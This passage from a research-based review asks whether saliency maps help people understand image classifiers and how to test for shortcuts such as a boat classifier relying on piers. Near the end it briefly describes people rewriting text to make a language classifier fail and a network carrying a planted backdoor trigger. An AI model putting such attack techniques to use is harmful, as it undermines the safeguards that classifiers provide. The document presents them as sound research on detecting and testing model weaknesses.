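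Preferring one score over another is harder to justify after seeing the results. On the brain scans, the main version of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had the best insertion score but did worse than most older methods on deletion. They give deletion less weight because removing tissue produces scans unlike any in the training set. But insertion starts with almost the entire picture missing, which is even less like a real scan. *Making Sense of Dependence* uses this argument to prefer deletion, the score on which its own method did best.

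## Do saliency maps help people understand a classifier?

A map can do well on automatic scores and still mislead the person who looks at it. Suppose the heatmap for the boat photograph highlights the hull. A viewer who expects a boat classifier to use the boat will probably trust both the map and the classifier, even though the map may be unfaithful and doesn't show which property of the hull the classifier used. The same viewer would be suspicious of a map that highlights the pier, although that map may be more accurate.

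People's expectations of saliency maps cause measurable errors, even among professionals. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. When a map marks an informative part of the picture, people tend to infer that the prediction is correct. They also tend to assume that correct predictions are based on relevant features and wrong predictions on irrelevant ones. Some professional developers stopped looking for other problems after finding an apparent one in a few maps.

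### Huskies, wolves and snow

Maps can also overturn people's expectations of a classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

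"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) tested whether explanations helped people judge a classifier that labels pictures as wolves or huskies. It showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but a husky on snow was labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labelled "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered again after seeing the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which displays the segments of a picture that count most towards the label. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

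| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change in the right direction, but the conditions were favourable. The students knew about spurious correlations, both errors already suggested that the classifier relied on snow, and anyone can recognise snow once a map isolates it. There was no control group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The students also judged only a bad classifier, so the explanations might also have lowered trust in a good one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small.

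The experiment measured trust and the ability to name a shortcut. Later studies have also measured whether people find a map satisfying and whether it helps them predict what the classifier will do or make better decisions. A map can improve one of these without improving the others.

### Satisfaction and trust

Ratings are the easiest outcome to collect, but the people who give them usually can't check the map, as was true of the 65 students who rated maps for Bhusal and colleagues. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, therefore collected ratings and also tested what people could do with the maps. They analyzed data from 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME).

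For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps. They estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six other photographs it would label correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
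| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Participants estimated accuracy significantly better with Grad-CAM than with either of the other methods, and made significantly better predictions about single photographs with it than with LIME, but their satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between methods. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

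The mathematical scores gave a third ranking. Guided Backpropagation was best on four of seven measures, including deletion and overlap with the object, although its maps can be almost identical for different classes. The scores also didn't consistently match how well people did. With Guided Backpropagation or LIME, people estimated accuracy better for classes with better deletion scores, but with Grad-CAM or LIME, they estimated it worse for classes with steadier maps. These associations rest on only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect them.

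More trust in a classifier is not a benefit in itself, since its predictions may be wrong. *HIVE* (2021), short for Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, reports studies with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. The explanations encouraged people to trust even wrong predictions. Explanations for right and wrong predictions were also too similar for people to tell which predictions were right.

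Both the tasks and the questions in *HIVE* have drawn criticism. In one task, participants had to pick the correct label from four, each identified by a number instead of its name and shown with its own map. They did better than chance, but Müller calls this a very weak comparison because only the maps distinguished the options. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the questionnaires ask for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas, on which people's opinions differ greatly. That criticism concerns classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but it applies to any rating of how well someone "understands" a heatmap.

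### Can people predict the classifier?

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its labels for new pictures. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment based on this idea, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new ones. They did this three times, with different pictures each time. Depending on their group, they studied the pictures with maps from one of six methods, with no maps, or with control maps that mark conspicuous parts of a picture without using the classifier. Nobody saw maps while predicting, because a map can give away a label without explaining how the classifier reached it.

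The experiment used three classification problems. The first repeated the husky and wolf problem, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third used a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the pictures were ones the classifier got wrong, so participants could not succeed just by naming the animal.

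For each method, Colin and colleagues computed

utility = (accuracy of people who studied with its maps) / (accuracy of people who studied without maps),

over all three rounds. In the husky and wolf problem, people without maps predicted 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent of labels correctly in the three tests, an average of 61.6. With Grad-CAM the figures were 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent, an average of 82.5, so its utility is 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over studying without maps:

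| Maps shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

This is stronger evidence than the original husky experiment, because separate groups did the task with and without maps, and the control maps show that a colourful overlay is not enough by itself. It supports the claim that maps can help people predict a classifier's behaviour. However, the best method depended on the problem. The plain gradient was one of the two weakest methods for huskies and wolves but tied for the best on leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

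### "Where" is not "what"

Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failure with the foxes. The maps might have been unfaithful, but their deletion scores for the foxes were not unusually bad. In the two problems where maps did help, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. The maps might also have been too complicated to read. The researchers estimated complexity from how far software could compress each map as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but complexity did not explain the failure with the foxes.

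The third explanation fitted better. A saliency map shows where to look but not what to look for there. Colin and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the regions the maps marked in the two classes. The more alike these regions looked, the less useful the maps were. People can recognize snow once a map marks it, but a map that marks the ears of both foxes doesn't show how the ears differ. The correlation is based on only three problems, and the fox problem differed from the other two in more than appearance. For example, an ordinary network's errors may not follow any rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples.

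The argument also applies to the boat photograph. If maps for "boat" keep marking piers, a viewer can guess that the classifier might also label an empty pier "boat". But if the maps mark the hull for both ferries and cargo ships, the viewer learns little about which label the classifier will give the next ship.

### A map designed to reveal the answer

If people fail with ordinary maps, the maps may be poor, or people may have trouble using even a very informative one. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) separated these possibilities with an "oracle" map, which they drew themselves following simple rules. They analysed the answers of 42 people with some experience of machine learning.

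In the first task, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about whether a picture contained a bus or a train. One network had learned from mislabelled pictures, in which cars, vans and trucks replaced buses and trains, so it worked as a car detector. The difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right choice. In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring a region that covered 36 per cent of the picture would change a network's answer. The oracle map marked a vehicle if the network had detected a bus or train. Otherwise, it marked randomly scattered spots, because blurring never changed the answer.

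Everyone first studied 32 examples. Some groups saw maps only with these examples, while others also saw them with the 12 test questions. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Maps | Choosing a network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 56.9 |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0 | 65.3 |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6 | 63.1 |
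| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2 | 54.2 |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6 | 68.1 |

After Im and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no group differed significantly from the group without maps. But each group had only about six people, giving a margin of error of around 10 percentage points either way, so maps could still have a useful benefit.

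When participants described the networks in their own words, about 42 per cent of those with oracle maps mentioned that one network responded to cars or other vehicles, against 17 per cent of those without maps. Yet the group with oracle maps did not choose significantly better. Some misread the maps, including one who thought that a network looked for "long horizontal smears". In the blur task, most people without maps noticed that blur never changed the network's answer when it had found no bus or train. Only 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps mentioned this, which suggests that the maps distracted them from a simple pattern.

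### Better decisions about the picture

A user who wants to know whether a photograph shows a boat may not need to understand the classifier. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether maps help with this kind of decision. They showed 320 lay people pictures, each with a network's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. About half judged everyday ImageNet pictures and the rest judged dog breeds. A third of the pictures contained tiny alterations designed to make the network fail.

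Some groups also saw a heatmap. One kind came from Grad-CAM and another from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for a small region that keeps the class score high. A third kind marked the main object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label. The average percentages of correct decisions were:

| Shown in addition to label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
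|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On the dog images, people were significantly less accurate with Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with the confidence score alone. Accuracy was also slightly lower with Grad-CAM, but that difference was not significant. When the dog images had been altered, explanations tended to make people accept the network's wrong label. The heatmaps typically marked part of the dog's body, which looks reasonable for almost any breed.

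Nguyen and colleagues also compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label when the classifier's confidence is high enough, using only the unaltered pictures and weighting them by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet the rule was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people with confidence scores 84.8 per cent and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. People shown maps made without the classifier also beat the rule by several points, so part of this benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than explaining the network. On the dogs the rule was right 81.1 per cent of the time and people with heatmaps 76.5 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that heatmaps made people and the network together less accurate than the network alone. But people who saw only the confidence score also did worse than the rule, so their limited knowledge of dog breeds probably explains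 much of the loss.

Localisation scores did not predict which maps would help. Their correlation with people's accuracy was highest for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where it was at most 0.22. In a smaller test with 11 researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM got 68.0 per cent of decisions right, compared with 76.7 per cent for the six who used similar pictures.

In one small experiment, saliency maps did not significantly improve the diagnoses of people with expertise in dermatology, even though such specialists know what to look for. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 specialists to diagnose ten pictures each with help from a model. The model first predicts named features of the skin, such as "plaque" or "scale", and then derives a diagnosis from them. All 12 could see and change these features,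 and half also saw saliency maps. The group with maps got 49 of 60 diagnoses right (81.7 per cent) and the other group 45 of 60 (75 per cent), which was not a significant difference (p = 0.09). The maps also had no significant effect on how often the specialists agreed with the model. In a second experiment, 104 lay people played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Seeing the list of named features significantly improved their play compared with advice alone, so telling people what a model has detected may be more useful than showing them where.

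Müller found similarly mixed results across the literature. Of the 47 studies that included a group without explanations, 55.3 per cent reported at least one benefit from saliency maps, 70.2 per cent at least one result showing no effect and 29.8 per cent at least one harm. The figures overlap because one study can report several results. Benefits were more common when people judged the AI than when they judged the picture, and most consistent when they looked for bugs or biases. Maps also helped people learn to distinguish similar categories. They rarely improved classification itself, and in one medical study they led experts to diagnose disease in normal images.

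The evidence therefore suggests that saliency maps help people predict what a classifier will do mainly when the classifier relies on something visible and easy to name, such as snow. Evidence that the maps improve people's decisions is weak and depends on the task. Satisfaction and trust don't establish either benefit, since people may value a map that doesn't help them.

### Comparing maps with what people mark

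Some recent studies evaluate saliency maps by how closely they match human judgement. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark one or two points that looked artificial in AI-generated pictures. They combined these points into a human map for each of 52 pictures. They then applied 16 saliency methods to networks trained to detect AI-generated pictures, and measured how closely the resulting maps resembled the human ones.

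Poletti and colleagues acknowledge that this measures plausibility. They take the methods' faithfulness as established by the papers that introduced them. That assumption is hard to defend, because in the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, six of these 16 methods highlighted a strip of the picture that the network could not use. Close agreement with people may not be desirable either, because a detector could be right to rely on faint textures that no participant noticed. When participants chose a person in the picture, they mostly marked the face and hands, and the maps resembled the human marks most closely in pictures without people.

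*On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had participants mark the part of an artwork that matched a description such as "convex mirror", then rank seven saliency maps. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a heatmap beside a partly hidden picture and answered the question "What is this object?" If the picture showed a boat beside a pier, a map that uncovered the boat would do well in this test even if the classifier had used only the pier.

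The regions people mark as important are not always the ones they use to recognise an image. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance to its label. They ranked the object that defined the label first and neglected its surroundings. A second group, shown the segments one at a time, recognised the scene from fewer segments when the order came from a neural network's map than when it came from the first group. The network's map included more context, which people also rely on to recognise scenes. Someone who outlines only the boat in an image might also have recognised it partly by the pier.

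### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

Radiologists can outline many diseases on an X-ray, so medical images offer a more expert standard for judging saliency maps. A team of radiologists and computer scientists used such outlines to test seven methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three others drew their own outlines so that the team could also compare the maps with human performance.

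All seven saliency methods located the findings less well than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24.0 per cent lower than the three radiologists'. Its brightest point also fell inside the outline 29.4 per cent less often. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. For two findings, however, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference better than the radiologists did.

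When a saliency map doesn't match a radiologist's outline, the map, the classifier or both may be at fault. For example, a classifier might recognise a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful map would then mark the drain instead of the area the radiologist outlined, which is a useful warning. But if the classifier uses the lung and the saliency method wrongly marks the drain, the map looks the same, and a hospital might reject a sound classifier.

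The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of Grad-CAM's map fell on the device in only 35.5 per cent of cases. The network may have used something that usually accompanies a device, or the map may have highlighted the wrong part of the image, and we can't tell which from the network's high accuracy.

Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and on long or irregular ones, which its coarse grid may partly explain. Its maps also tended to match the outlines better when the network was more confident, though the correlation was a modest 0.285. Neither pattern proves that the method was at fault, since a small lesion may also be harder for the network to use. The outlines are also uncertain. The radiologists agreed best with the reference on enlarged hearts, and even there the average overlap was only 0.72.

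Müller and colleagues add that people may be mistaken about which areas of an image matter most. For example, a pier may be better evidence of a boat than the viewer assumed, and outlining the boat more carefully would not reveal this.

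## How can one test whether a classifier relies on the pier?

If a heatmap highlights the pier, the classifier may rely on it, and one can test this by changing the pier and seeing whether the prediction changes. The test is still needed when the pier is dark on the heatmap, because the classifier may rely on it anyway. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example in which the map highlights a sofa although the lakeside around it influences the prediction.

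### Four groups of photographs

The test needs photographs with a boat and a pier, with a boat only, with a pier only, and with neither. The tester runs the classifier on all of them and compares the average boat scores. Four invented classifiers show what the comparison can reveal. In the top row is the earlier toy model, whose score levels off once either region is in view:

| Classifier | Boat and pier | Boat only | Pier only | Neither |
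|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough (toy model) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the pier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pier helps | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Needs both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the pier from a photograph of a boat at a pier does not change the boat score of either the toy model or the classifier that ignores piers. The toy model's gradient for the pier is also 0 for that photograph. The two classifiers differ only on photographs of a pier without a boat, to which the toy model gives the full boat score and the other classifier gives none.

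When the pier merely helps, it adds 0.2 to the score whether or not there is a boat. If any score above 0.5 is labelled "boat", this classifier still recognises a boat at sea and doesn't mistake an empty pier for one. But the pier can change the label when the score is close to 0.5. For example, a boat half hidden in fog might score 0.4 alone and 0.6 beside a pier.

The interaction measures how far the pier's effect depends on the boat:

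interaction = (boat and pier − boat only) − (pier only − neither).

It is −1 for the toy model, where hull and pier can replace each other, and +1 for the classifier that needs both. It is 0 both where the pier merely helps and where the classifier ignores it, so the tester also has to look at the separate differences to tell these cases apart.

Adding the same amount to every class score changes no prediction, so the comparison should use either the probability of "boat" or the gap between the boat score and a rival's. These two measures can give different impressions of the pier's effect. Suppose there is only one rival label, and the gap is 3 with boat and pier, 1 with the boat only, −4 with the pier only and −6 with neither. The pier adds 2 to the gap whether or not there is a boat, but it raises the probability of "boat" by 22 percentage points when there is a boat and by less than 2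 when there isn't.

A single set of four pictures proves little, because the classifier may respond to some quirk of that harbour. If it labels 30 of 200 empty piers "boat", the rate is 15 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The tester should compare this with the rate for pictures with neither object, since every classifier makes some mistakes. Those pictures should still show water, because a comparison with pictures of streets would measure the effect of pier and water together.

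### Collecting or editing the pictures

Real photographs of empty piers and of boats at sea look natural, but the groups may differ in more than the pier. For example, moored boats usually have their sails down. Editing a photograph keeps the rest of the scene fixed. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2019) removed selected objects from pictures and measured how the models responded.

Editing can leave traces that the classifier uses. Blacking out the boat to make a pier-only picture leaves a boat-shaped hole, and a classifier that recognises hulls by their outline might still output "boat". The tester would then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the pier. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) describes this problem for a system that identifies individual jaguars. The paper fills the hole with generated background and divides the system's performance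 on these pictures by its performance on the animal alone. A lower ratio means less reliance on the surroundings.

Another remedy is to compare two edited pictures. *Noise or Signal* (2020) pastes objects onto backgrounds from their own broad category or from a random one, and uses the difference in accuracy to measure reliance on backgrounds. Both versions contain traces of pasting, so the effects of those traces should largely cancel. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses the same kind of pair, keeping the object's pixels, size and position fixed. It then repeats the comparison with the background removed, to check that the result doesn't depend on a particular replacement.

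*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) adds a direct control by cutting out each object and blending it back into its own surroundings. Any change in the classifier's output must then come from the editing itself. The paper also looks for the object-background pairing that causes the most trouble, then measures it again on different photographs and with different classifiers. A tester who tries fifty piers and reports only the most misleading one needs the same precaution, because one of the fifty will look bad by chance.

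Removing any large region may lower the score, whatever the region shows. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) therefore fills in a lesion on a mammogram with the surrounding tissue, records the fall in score, and subtracts the average fall for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If removing the pier lowers the boat score by 0.30 and removing pier-shaped pieces of water lowers it by 0.25 on average, only 0.05 of the fall is specific to the pier.

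Plain backgrounds avoid the need for a convincing replacement but look unlike any real scene. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), accuracy on cut-out objects varied little between black, white and noisy backgrounds, which suggests that the choice among those three matters little. The same paper ran a large-scale version of the pier-only test, using 35 models and backgrounds without the object. All 35 predicted the missing object's class more often than chance.

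Some features cannot be cut out of a picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) includes a colour cast that differs between two hospitals and the size of an ovarian follicle, a small structure. The classifier must judge the follicle's stage of growth. For a boat, the equivalents might be evening light or the height of the camera. The tester can recolour or rescale whole pictures, or measure the feature in real photographs and sort them into four groups. Sorting requires a cut-off, and many of the follicles in the study were close to the cut-off between small and large.

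### When a few pixels are enough

The four-group test assumes that the classifier uses things people can name. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that it may not. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ.

Here f_c is the probability of class c, x_S is the picture with every pixel outside S replaced by the average colour, and τ is a chosen confidence level, such as 0.99.

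To find such a subset, software repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the probability least, until no pixels remain. It then restores the pixels one by one, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches τ. This takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a 32-by-32-pixel picture, and would take over a billion for one of 224 by 224. For large pictures, Carter and colleagues therefore use gradients to choose many pixels to mask at each step. The resulting subset is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

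On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the networks reached 99 per cent confidence with fewer than 5 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 50 scattered dots in which people could see nothing meaningful. One network classified 92.5 per cent of the full test pictures correctly, and its accuracy was the same when Carter and colleagues kept only the best 5 per cent of pixels. With a random 5 per cent, its accuracy was 10 per cent, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, the pixels sufficient for a confident classification often lay along the edges of the picture.

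New networks trained only on such fragments did almost as well on fragments of test pictures as ordinary networks do on full pictures. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns in the benchmark, which any classifier trained for accuracy could exploit. But the original network had the whole picture as input when the software chose the pixels, so their positions may partly encode its answer, much as the shape of the holes did in Rong and colleagues' tests of retraining. The fragments also transferred poorly between networks. One network classified 94.8 per cent of its own fragments correctly, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified only 25.8 per cent of them correctly.

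The result also depends on what fills the masked area. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, the average probability of the class over ten pictures was 0.682 when everything except the selected pixels was grey, and 0.934 when it was blurred. A blurred picture still shows roughly where the water and the pier are.

Adding or removing whole boats and piers would not reveal that a classifier relies on dots along the image border. If a subset of pixels sufficient for the classifier's prediction includes a few from the pier, that does not show that the classifier recognises piers.

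### Turning many maps into a testable claim

SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups, mainly by where they are bright. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, instead go by what the bright area shows. A second model divides each picture into named segments, such as "hull", "pier" and "water". Their Segment Attribution Table then lists, for each segment,

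average attribution = (sum of the attributions in the segment) / (number of pixels in the segment).

They drop the sign only after averaging, so a pier with as much negative as positive attribution gets a value near 0. They combine the tables in two ways. The relative version averages only over pictures that contain the pier, while the absolute version averages over all pictures and counts those without the pier as 0. If the pier appears in 10 of 100 pictures and averages 0.8 there, the relative version gives 0.8 and the absolute version gives 0.08. The relative version is better for finding a rare shortcut.

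To test the tables, Hinns and Martens put watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15 per cent of the training zebras had it. Accuracy on test pictures with and without watermarks stayed fairly similar until the share passed 25 per cent, so the tables revealed the problem at a lower share than accuracy did. Clark and colleagues found that a watermark can be bright on the maps of networks that have learned nothing from it. Conspicuousness alone doesn't explain Hinns and Martens's result, however, because the watermark's rank rose with its share in training while the test pictures stayed the same.

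The tables include only the segments on the list. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve characteristic parts of the animals, edited the list, and for this experiment replaced "neck" with "watermark". If an analyst hadn't thought of piers, the tables might have no row for them. The segmenting model can also generate segments without a list, but then the result depends on what it detects.

Segments aren't necessary for a method called OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed mainly for medical images, where people may not be able to see the shortcut. It compares three models. For the boat question these would be the classifier under test, a boat classifier trained on data in which piers are equally common with and without boats, and a pier detector. OSCAR divides every picture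 into regions, ranks them by average attribution, and takes each region's median rank over all pictures. It then asks whether the tested classifier ranks regions as the pier detector does, beyond what the balanced classifier would lead one to expect. One measure of this is the partial correlation

(r_TP − r_TB · r_PB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_PB²)),

where r is the correlation between two rankings and T, P and B stand for the tested classifier, the pier detector and the balanced classifier. With r_TP = 0.7, r_TB = 0.5 and r_PB = 0.4, the result is 0.63. A permutation test, which repeats the calculation on shuffled data, shows how often chance alone would produce such a value.

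This gives a definite claim with a p-value, but someone must label the piers and train two more models. A correlation between maps also isn't evidence of how the classifier behaves when the pier is removed. Using the median also relies on the shortcut staying in roughly the same place. If piers are on the left in half the pictures and on the right in the other half, the combined ranking may show neither.

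Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, address this by comparing the models separately on each picture and then grouping pictures with similar results. On five datasets, they found several distinct patterns within the same dataset, with different error rates. They also covered the regions that the tested model shared with the balanced one. This made classification substantially worse, so those regions did contain evidence the model needed. Weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions inside the network generally narrowed the accuracy gaps between groups of pictures.

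A region scores highly on these maps if the classifier and the pier detector both rank it higher than expected, or if both rank it lower. A bright region may therefore be one that has little influence on either model.

Even a reliable average over many maps can have more than one cause. For *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (2025), Sielemann, Barner and colleagues generated six sets of artificial traffic-sign pictures. Three sets showed each sign in its usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings. They trained networks on each set and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign.

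For one network and front-facing signs, this share was 65.9 per cent after training with random surroundings and 63.3 per cent after training with the usual ones. This difference is in the expected direction, as were most of the other comparisons. But the share rose by 3 to 7 points when a network only had to tell apart signs of the same shape, probably because a network has to look at the border between sign and background to recognise a triangle. These networks also had 25 kinds of sign to distinguish instead of 82, which may account for some of the change.

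The surroundings made little difference to accuracy when each network was tested on both kinds of picture. The network trained with the usual surroundings scored 99.89 per cent on similar pictures and 99.80 per cent on pictures with random surroundings. The network trained with random surroundings scored 99.88 and 99.83 per cent. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not a fault in itself and that its cause needs investigating.

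### Correcting the shortcut

Once the test has confirmed a shortcut, the developer can collect more photographs of boats at sea and of empty piers. When that isn't possible, the developer can try to repair the classifier with the existing pictures, using one of several methods. Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on nine datasets, most of them extremely imbalanced. In the boat example, the equivalent of one such dataset would be 490 pictures of boats at piers, 490 of scenes with neither, 10 of boats alone and 10 of empty piers. Only eight pictures from each rare group would be available for training, and two for choosing settings.

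Before correction, ordinary accuracy hid the problem. In a task where the network should judge the brightness of a small square but could use the background instead, it scored 97.5 per cent on validation pictures with the same imbalance. With equal numbers from all four groups, it scored 51.1 per cent, and in the worst group 1.8 per cent. The last column below gives the average accuracy over the four groups, averaged again over the nine datasets:

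| Method | What it does | What it needs beforehand | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 64.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | group labels for some pictures | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | retrains the network with more weight on groups it gets wrong | group labels for all training pictures | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | removes the shortcut's direction from the activations in one layer | labels showing which pictures contain the shortcut | 75.2% |
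| RR-ClArC | retrains with a penalty for responding to that direction | the same | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | adds edited pictures to the training set | an image generator and a teacher to label the edits | 84.1% |

CFKD had the best result on six of the nine datasets. It edits each picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher checks whether the object itself has changed. If the classifier no longer predicts "boat" when only the pier has faded, the teacher still identifies a boat, and CFKD adds the picture to the training set with that label. This produces pictures of boats without piers and piers without boats, which the original data lacked. CFKD failed completely on one set of tissue images, where accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why.

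The comparison favours CFKD because its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, brought in knowledge that the biased pictures didn't contain. DFR had to reuse training pictures that the classifier had already memorised, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. Bender also helped create CFKD.

All the other methods depend on knowing which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get this information from SpRAy, but it produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, usually after a person had drawn the groups by hand. In one rare group, only 20 per cent of the labels were right. When the intended shortcut was a person's gender, SpRAy tended to group the pictures by background colour. A person or an object detector could easily label the pictures that contain a pier, but only after someone had suspected that the classifier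 relied on piers.

### Have saliency maps led to discoveries?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that saliency research has taught people very little they didn't already know about models. A map describes one input, so it is a poor guide to how the model handles very different inputs. He also suspected that people could learn the same things by checking which test examples a model gets right and wrong, and he knew of no paper that had compared the two approaches.

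Casper allows one exception. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues showed people which words most affected a language classifier, which helped them rewrite passages to make it fail. Casper counts this as new knowledge about the model, though it took a lot of human work and covered only variations on existing passages.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on a network with a planted trigger, a small pattern that makes the network give a chosen wrong answer. They measured the distance between each map and an ideal one marking only the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map. A blank map is hard to beat when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 4 per cent of the picture, a blank map has an average error of 0.04. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a value of 0.05 has an error of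 0.048, although a viewer would find the trigger at once. Casper and colleagues accept that a map can score worse than a blank one and still be informative.

The horse photographs seem to be a second exception, since a heatmap first drew attention to their source tag. But the classifier did better on tagged photographs, so someone who separated the pictures it got right from those it got wrong might have noticed the tag without a map. In the husky experiment by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, many more students named the snow or the background as a feature the classifier might use after seeing explanations than after seeing only pictures and predictions. This is only weak evidence against Casper's suspicion, because the experiment had no control group.
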